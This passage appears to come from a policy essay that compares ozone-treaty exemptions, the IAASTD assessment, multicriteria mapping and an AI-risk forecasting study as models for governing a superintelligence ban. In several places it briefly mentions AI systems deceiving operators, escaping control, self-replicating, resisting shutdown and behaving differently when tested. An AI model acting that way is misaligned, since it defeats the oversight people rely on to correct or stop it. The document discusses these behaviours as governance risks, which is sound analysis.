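Disclosure doesn't solve the problem of who pays for the experts. The panel's members are volunteers, and some companies have stopped giving staff time off to serve or paying their travel costs. A volunteer panel on AI would probably have too many company experts instead, because AI companies could easily afford to send them.

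Even cooperative companies withhold some information. Airlines still depend on halon to put out fires in cargo holds, but nobody makes new halon for this purpose, and the panel expects the available supply to run out around 2035, plus or minus four years. To make that estimate, it needed to know how much halon aircraft contain. An aviation industry group provided averages for each class of aircraft, to avoid revealing confidential figures for particular models. Those averages were good enough to estimate the halon supply, but averages would be of little use to a panel that had to know whether a particular AI system was dangerous.

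### A nomination for an AI system

Suppose governments banned training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, as in the MIRI draft, and added an essential-use procedure. Switzerland might then nominate a run of 10²⁵ operations to train a system that designs antibiotics. The system would work only on this task, in one guarded data centre with no internet connection.

Drug-resistant infections kill many people, so new antibiotics are probably necessary for health. But CFC inhalers were already keeping patients alive, whereas nobody could be sure that the Swiss system would find a useful drug. An exemption for "drug discovery" could also cover a new wrinkle cream, so the panel would have to define the permitted use narrowly.

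The condition on alternatives would be harder to judge. Chemists could search for antibiotics with smaller AI systems that the ban allowed, though the search might take ten years instead of two. The 1992 test doesn't specify how much slower an alternative can be and still count as feasible. Better algorithms might also let a permitted system match the nominated one before the review ended. A round of methyl bromide exemptions in the United States could take up to three years from a grower's application to the final rule, according to the EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*.

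To meet the requirement to minimise use, Switzerland would have to show that no smaller training run would be enough. The closest thing to an emission would be a leak of the system's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, since anyone who had them could run a copy. The panel would therefore look closely at security.

The condition on stocks could be surprisingly strict for AI, because people can use a trained model repeatedly, whereas CFCs are gone once sprayed. If another country already had a suitable system under an earlier exemption, Switzerland might have to use that one instead of training its own.

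The panel might then recommend one training run and two years of use. It would have found that people needed the system and had no good alternative, but it would not have found the system safe. In the 1992 test, the words "acceptable from the standpoint of environment and health" apply only to alternatives. Governments knew the CFCs in inhalers were harmful and allowed them for the sake of patients.

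The Swiss system might meet every condition and still design poisons as readily as antibiotics, or deceive its operators. Governments would have to add a safety condition, which would again raise the question of who decides how much risk is acceptable. They could set a limit in advance and have the panel check whether the system stays within it. Checking a weaker, restricted system would be easier than judging a superintelligence, because the panel could at least test it before anyone used it widely.

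The critical-use test would be a poor model for AI. A government could declare that its drug companies would suffer a significant market disruption without an AI system, and the panel would have no power to question this. Almost any commercially valuable AI system could pass this test.

But the methyl bromide committee has one rule worth copying. Under the Ozone Secretariat's procedures, if a country doesn't supply enough information, the committee must classify its nomination as "unable to assess" and explain what was missing. A company that withheld its most important safety tests could get the same classification. Governments could still overrule the experts. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXIV/9*, they agreed only that they "should strive to respect" the panel's results.

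### Why the exemptions were tolerable

Mistakes about exemptions for ozone-depleting chemicals were tolerable partly because scientists could measure the damage and the gases that caused it. The panel's estimates of halon emissions agree well with measurements of the air, and researchers have detected 4,000 to 9,000 tonnes a year of unexplained methyl bromide emissions from China. Nobody has measured the harm a superintelligence would do, and no test like air sampling would reveal a secret AI project. Inspectors could look for large data centres to learn how much computing somebody is doing, but that wouldn't tell them what the resulting system is like.

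The chemicals were also well known. Methyl bromide is the same substance in Canada as in China, so a government that allowed 2.85 tonnes of it knew what it was allowing. Developers, by contrast, find out much of what an AI system can do only after training it. A panel could make a reasonable guess about a restricted system similar to earlier ones, but not about a superintelligence.

Small exemptions also did little harm. The world has phased out about 62,000 tonnes of methyl bromide. Canada's last exemption was for less than one part in 20,000 of that, and presumably caused a similarly small share of the damage. A single superintelligence that escaped human control could cause all the harm that a ban on superintelligence was meant to prevent, so an exemption for even one would not be small.

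Finally, governments could correct a mistake by ending the exemption. The ozone layer recovers slowly, and over Antarctica it will need until about 2066. If the Swiss system behaved badly, its operators could correct the mistake by switching it off, as long as nobody had copied it and it had not helped anyone make a weapon. People might be unable to switch off a superintelligence.

An exemption procedure could therefore make sense for restricted systems well below superintelligence. It might make a ban last longer, because people who wanted new medicines would not have to campaign to lift it entirely. An exemption for superintelligence itself would be far more dangerous, however urgent the need.

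The ozone treaty also gives no example of a ban ending. Governments granted exemptions only until people no longer needed the chemicals. Under the *Statement on Superintelligence*, the ban could end once scientists had enough evidence that superintelligence was safe. The treaty's technology panel has become good at judging whether people can do without a chemical, but nobody has ever asked it to judge whether a banned chemical is safe after all.

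## Genetically modified crops and the mapping of disagreement

Governments have tried to assess genetically modified (GM) crops, a disputed technology, in roughly the way the IPCC assesses the climate. That assessment ended in 2008, after several large GM companies had walked out, and three major farming countries never fully approved it. Two researchers in Britain had earlier taken a different approach to GM crops, asking experts to show exactly where and why they disagreed without trying to get them to agree. Some scholars think scientific panels should do this more often, and superintelligence is an obvious candidate for it.

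### The agricultural assessment

The International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology for Development (IAASTD) began in 2002 with talks among the World Bank, companies and campaign groups on what scientists knew about GM crops. After eleven consultations involving more than 800 people, the planners widened the subject to how agricultural knowledge of every kind could reduce hunger and poverty without ruining the environment. Robert Watson, a former chairman of the IPCC, directed the work. According to IAASTD's *Global Summary for Decision Makers*, about 400 experts wrote the reports, which went through two rounds of review, and governments approved the summaries in detail.

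The assessment differed from the IPCC mainly in the Bureau that oversaw it. Governments held 30 of its seats, and companies, campaign groups, farmers, consumers and international organisations held another 30. Scoones (2009), in *The politics of global assessments*, notes that Greenpeace and the Pesticide Action Network sat on it alongside Syngenta, which makes GM seeds, and the food company Unilever. The organisers hoped that people who had helped to run the assessment would accept its findings. A co-chair later told Scoones that at one stage "no one trusted anyone else" and that one member kept walking out.

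Scoones, drawing on about thirty interviews with participants, describes how the two sides reached a stalemate over GM crops. Supporters talked mostly about what the crops could do in future if companies were free to develop them. Opponents replied that field results so far were weak, and added objections about patents and corporate control that no field trial could answer. People who want to build superintelligence also argue from benefits nobody has seen yet.

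Governments eventually approved a text that gave no overall verdict on GM crops. IAASTD's *Executive Summary of the Synthesis Report* says that some GM crops had raised yields by 10–33% in some places, but that yields had fallen in others. It adds that assessment lagged behind the technology, that information could be "anecdotal and contradictory", and that patents might raise costs and discourage farmers from saving seed.

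By then Monsanto, Syngenta and BASF had resigned. FarmingUK's *Biotech companies desert international agriculture project* reports that they left after a draft highlighted the risks of GM crops. They had wanted the draft to say that their technology could help secure the food supply. Hilbeck recalls in *The IAASTD report and some of its fallout a personal note* that the companies objected mainly to the biotechnology text, which Hilbeck and Deborah Keith, a Syngenta scientist, had helped to write. Keith complained in New Scientist that "social science seems to have taken the place of scientific analysis".

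At the final meeting, in Johannesburg in April 2008, 57 governments approved the reports. According to a lead author's account published by IATP, an American institute that studies farm policy, delegates changed many passages to win over Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States. Those four still didn't sign, though Britain did later, bringing the total to 58. The other three recorded their reservations in an annex, where Canada asked for "more substantial, balanced and objective analysis". China approved the summary, but it and the United States stated in a note that the whole biotechnology section was neither balanced nor comprehensive.

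Participants also failed to agree on how to describe the future. Modellers proposed four detailed scenarios to 2050, but others thought the models' assumptions excluded the kinds of farming they favoured. The Bureau dropped the planned chapter and settled for a simpler set of projections.

Part of the trouble was the breadth of the question. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no substantiated evidence that food from GM crops was less safe to eat than other food. Scientists can agree on that and still disagree about whether poor farmers should depend on patented seed. The IAASTD acknowledged the problem and listed "diverse and conflicting interpretations" of events among its key findings, but governments still had to approve a single text. Scoones quotes a description of the outcome as a "lowest common denominator" analysis, and argues that such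 assessments should make disputes about values and assumptions explicit. Some participants defended the result as a sensible way to set aside an unhelpful quarrel.

The assessment's influence is hard to judge. The catalogue entry from IPBES, the UN-backed panel on biodiversity, titled *International Assessment of Agricultural Science and Technology for Development*, lists no review of the assessment's effect on policy and records that three leading agricultural producers did not fully approve it.

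### How multicriteria mapping works

Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, developed multicriteria mapping in the late 1990s. In an early trial paid for by Unilever, he and Sue Mayer of GeneWatch, a group critical of genetic engineering, studied GM oilseed rape. According to the record of the resulting report, *Rethinking risk* (Stirling and Mayer, 1999), they consulted environmental and consumer groups. They interviewed twelve leading figures, who, according to the University of Sussex's *Multicriteria Mapping*, came from GM companies, government bodies, scientific advisory committees, university research institutes and environmental organisations.

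*Multicriteria Mapping Manual* (Stirling and Coburn, 2014) gives instructions for such an interview. The participant first looks at a short list of options and can add others. In the British study, the options included organic farming, conventional farming, and growing GM oilseed rape under various controls. The participant then chooses the criteria for judging the options, such as the effect on wild plants or on farmers' incomes. Participants who hold principles that they will not trade against anything else can use them to rule out an option.

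Next, the participant gives every remaining option two scores on each criterion, one on pessimistic assumptions and one on optimistic ones, and explains the assumptions. Finally, the participant decides how much weight each criterion deserves. A computer program combines the answers:

total score = sum of (weight of each criterion × score on that criterion)

The program shows each option as a bar running from a pessimistic total to an optimistic one. A long bar means the participant is unsure how the option will perform. Participants can see how changing an answer affects their ranking, and revise their answers if the result looks wrong to them. The researchers then compare the participants' rankings and reasons. If two people give similar scores but different weights, they disagree about what matters.

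Mayer and Stirling (2004) state the main lesson in the subtitle of *GM crops*, "Those who choose the questions determine the answers". An expert who compares a GM crop only with intensive conventional farming may find it an improvement, while one who includes organic farming may not. *A Novel Approach to the Appraisal of Technological Risk* (Stirling and Mayer, 2001) argues that official risk assessments neglect many possible effects. *Finding a precautionary approach to technological developments* (2002) compares the mapping with Europe's rules for GM crops and also finds the official assessment narrow.

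Twelve interviews cannot show how common each view is, and the researchers chose whom to interview. Mayer also had a known position on GM crops, although a food company funded the study. The study is better evidence that the method can work with hostile parties in the same exercise than it is evidence that official regulators were wrong.

Mapping sometimes produces a clear result. In 2012 researchers at the University of East Anglia used it to compare proposals for engineering the climate with ways of cutting emissions. The participants disagreed widely and were very uncertain, but the climate engineering proposals consistently scored lower. A British study of how to deal with a shortage of kidneys for transplant also found that some policies did clearly better than others. EJOLT's *Guide to MCE*, written for environmental campaigners, warns that the method may not give a clear final result.

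### An example with three options

Suppose a panel asks two appraisers, Ruth and Omar, what to do about a ban on superintelligence. They consider two criteria, preventing a catastrophe and gaining benefits such as new medicines. To keep the example simple, they agree on all the scores, which run from 0 (worst) to 100 (best). Each score is a pair of numbers, the first pessimistic and the second optimistic.

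| Option | Preventing a catastrophe | Benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the ban | 70–90 | 10–20 |
| Permit one supervised project | 30–80 | 40–70 |
| Lift the ban | 10–60 | 40–100 |

The ban gets less than full marks for preventing a catastrophe because somebody might break it. Ruth gives 80% of the weight to preventing a catastrophe and 20% to benefits, so her pessimistic total for keeping the ban is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 10 = 58. Omar gives 30% to preventing a catastrophe and 70% to benefits.

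| Option | Ruth's total | Omar's total |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the ban | 58–76 | 28–41 |
| Permit one supervised project | 32–78 | 37–73 |
| Lift the ban | 16–68 | 31–88 |

Under pessimistic assumptions, Ruth would keep the ban and Omar would permit the supervised project. Under optimistic ones, Ruth would narrowly prefer the project and Omar would lift the ban. A panel that had to agree on one sentence might recommend the project, since neither ever ranks it last. But Ruth would accept it only if the optimists were right about its safety, and a single sentence could easily leave out that condition.

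In this example, if better evidence raised the project's pessimistic safety score from 30 to more than 62.5, Ruth would prefer the project even on pessimistic assumptions. However, no experiment would show whether Ruth or Omar had the right weights.

Adding up scores is flawed when one possible outcome is extinction, because enough points for new medicines can offset a high chance that everyone dies. Under Stirling and Coburn's method, an appraiser who thinks that no benefit could justify a serious risk of extinction can rule out an option on principle, whatever its score.

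### The case for plural advice and the replies

Stirling makes the broader case in *Keep it complex*, a 2010 article in Nature. Politicians like experts to give one definite answer because they can then present a decision as purely scientific. Stirling's 2012 slides, *Opening Up Scientific Incertitude*, quote Tony Blair's promise to make decisions on genetic modification "on the basis of sound science". Stirling wants experts to give "plural and conditional" advice instead, setting out several reasonable conclusions and the assumptions that lead to each.

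The argument depends on Stirling's distinction between four kinds of incomplete knowledge. Experts face risk when they know the possible outcomes and can estimate their probabilities. They face uncertainty when they know the outcomes but have no good basis for the probabilities, ambiguity when they disagree about which outcomes matter or how to define them, and ignorance when they don't know all the possible outcomes. Stirling thinks experts too often treat the last three as risk. Superintelligence involves all three, since people disagree about what would count as keeping control and may not have thought of every way to lose it.

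Mike Hulme, a geographer who has written widely about the IPCC, argued in a 2013 essay that an assessment can be authoritative without being consensual, and suggested that the IPCC would lose little by giving more space to disagreement. The following year, Silke Beck, Hulme and colleagues argued in the journal GAIA that no single model suits every global expert body, and that the design of these bodies is a legitimate matter for political dispute.

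In *Beyond Counting Climate Consensus* (2017), Warren Pearce, Hulme and colleagues criticised efforts to persuade the public by repeating that 97% of climate scientists agree that people are warming the planet. They thought this kept the debate focused on whether the science was settled rather than on what to do about the warming, where people can reasonably disagree.

John Cook, who had led one of the studies behind the 97% figure, replied that the public underestimates how far scientists agree, partly because opponents of climate policy have spent years telling people otherwise. Naomi Oreskes, a historian of such campaigns, also defended communicating the consensus. The Global Climate Coalition's attack on the 1995 report supports their argument. If the IPCC had published a map of opinions that year, the coalition would have quoted the most sceptical one.

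Defenders of the IPCC can also point to its rules on recording minority views and rating agreement. These rules are a fair answer to the charge that the IPCC suppresses dissent, but a weaker answer to Stirling, because authors don't have to show how each conclusion would change under different assumptions and can still leave extreme outcomes out of the summary to reach agreement.

The two sides are partly talking about different situations. An agreed text on superintelligence would hide real disagreement, but a map would mislead readers if it presented human-caused warming as an open question. A company could still use a map to manufacture doubt, for example by recruiting appraisers who scored its project at 100. The method gives some protection because all appraisers have to explain their scores, but only if readers look at the explanations as well as the bars.

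### Why forecasters disagree about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how people make predictions, has tried something similar for AI. In a 2022 tournament, it found large disagreements between specialists and generalist forecasters about threats to humanity. The next year it brought 22 people together to find out why they disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises the project.

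Eleven participants were concerned about AI, all of them specialists. The other eleven were sceptics, most of them "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023 they read background material, argued online and in video calls, and made forecasts. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

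| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI causes severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Neither group moved far towards the other. The second row includes a major fall in population and very low well-being as well as extinction, so the two rows don't measure the same harm. But the gap between the groups is so much smaller in the second row that part of their dispute must be about when things might go wrong and how badly. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), even some sceptics see "a real chance of a catastrophe" over that period.

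The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. The researchers compared cruxes by estimating how much each person would learn from the answer. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 20% and thinks that a certain test has a 30% chance of finding dangerous behaviour. A positive result would raise the forecast to 27% and a negative one would lower it to 17%. On average, the forecast would move by 0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 3 = 4.2 percentage points. In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute, an imaginary forecaster named Eve would keep her estimate at 3% even if a cyberattack killed or injured at least a hundred people, so the question has no value as a crux for her.

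One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected even this to narrow the twenty-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point. They attributed most of the disagreement to longer-term expectations and general outlook, including how quickly the world tends to change and how far to trust theoretical arguments.

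This was a small study of people picked because they disagreed, so it doesn't show how opinion divides among experts in general. The forecasts are also more than three years old. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), published in the journal Risk Analysis, describes the work, and its subtitle refers to "the limits of adversarial collaboration".

A 2025 survey suggests that some of the disagreement has a simpler cause, unfamiliarity with the arguments. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found two broad camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that systems with very different goals would all have reasons to seek resources and resist being switched off. Hearing such arguments might change some experts' minds, but the forecasters had weeks to study each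 other's arguments and it made little difference.

The forecasting study is discouraging for a panel on superintelligence. If the most informative tests of the next few years would close only a twentieth of the gap, a ban that depended on consensus could last for decades. But the gap matters less for some decisions. Suppose governments would accept a risk of at most one in a million per year. The sceptics' 0.12%, spread over the 77 years to 2100, is about 16 in a million per year. Both groups' forecasts are above the limit, so they could agree that AI development as they expected it to go would fail the test, even though their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of more than 150.

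### Whether a map could end a ban

The *Statement on Superintelligence* asks for consensus before a ban is lifted, and a map of disagreement does not meet that condition. If a third of a panel's appraisers expected a catastrophe, its map would show that there was no consensus. Supporters of a ban might also fear that governments would weaken the condition by lifting the ban once a map contained enough respectable opinions in favour.

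This objection holds for most maps, but not for one on which every appraiser reaches the same conclusion, for whatever reasons. In the example, this would happen if research raised the supervised project's pessimistic safety score above 90, the ban's optimistic score. The project would then beat the ban on both criteria even if everything went badly for the project and well for the ban. Ruth, Omar and anyone else who accepted the scores would prefer the project, whatever weights they gave the criteria. Their agreement would be stronger than an approved sentence because it would not depend on vague wording or on people giving way in late-night negotiations.

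The appraisers would still be agreeing only that the project was better than the ban, not that it was safe. To judge safety, governments would need to include a fixed safety threshold among the criteria. The result would also hold only for the appraisers, options and criteria on the map. Somebody could always add a new criterion, such as the danger of one country dominating the rest, or reject every superintelligence on principle.

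A panel would therefore have to decide which assumptions were reasonable. It could fairly discard a score that contradicted the evidence, just as IPCC authors can reject a claim that most of the literature contradicts. It would have no such grounds for discarding Ruth's weights or a principle against risking extinction. If it excluded people with those views and then announced that no reasonable assumptions supported a ban, the exclusion would have produced the consensus.

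A map would be more useful while a ban was in force. For each dispute, the panel could ask the appraisers what evidence would change their scores, and by how much, as the forecasters did with their cruxes. If Ruth and a more optimistic colleague disagreed about whether a safety method would work on systems that can tell when they are being tested, governments could pay for experiments on that question first. If they differed only in how much weight they gave each criterion, more experiments would not help, and governments would have to decide whose priorities to follow.
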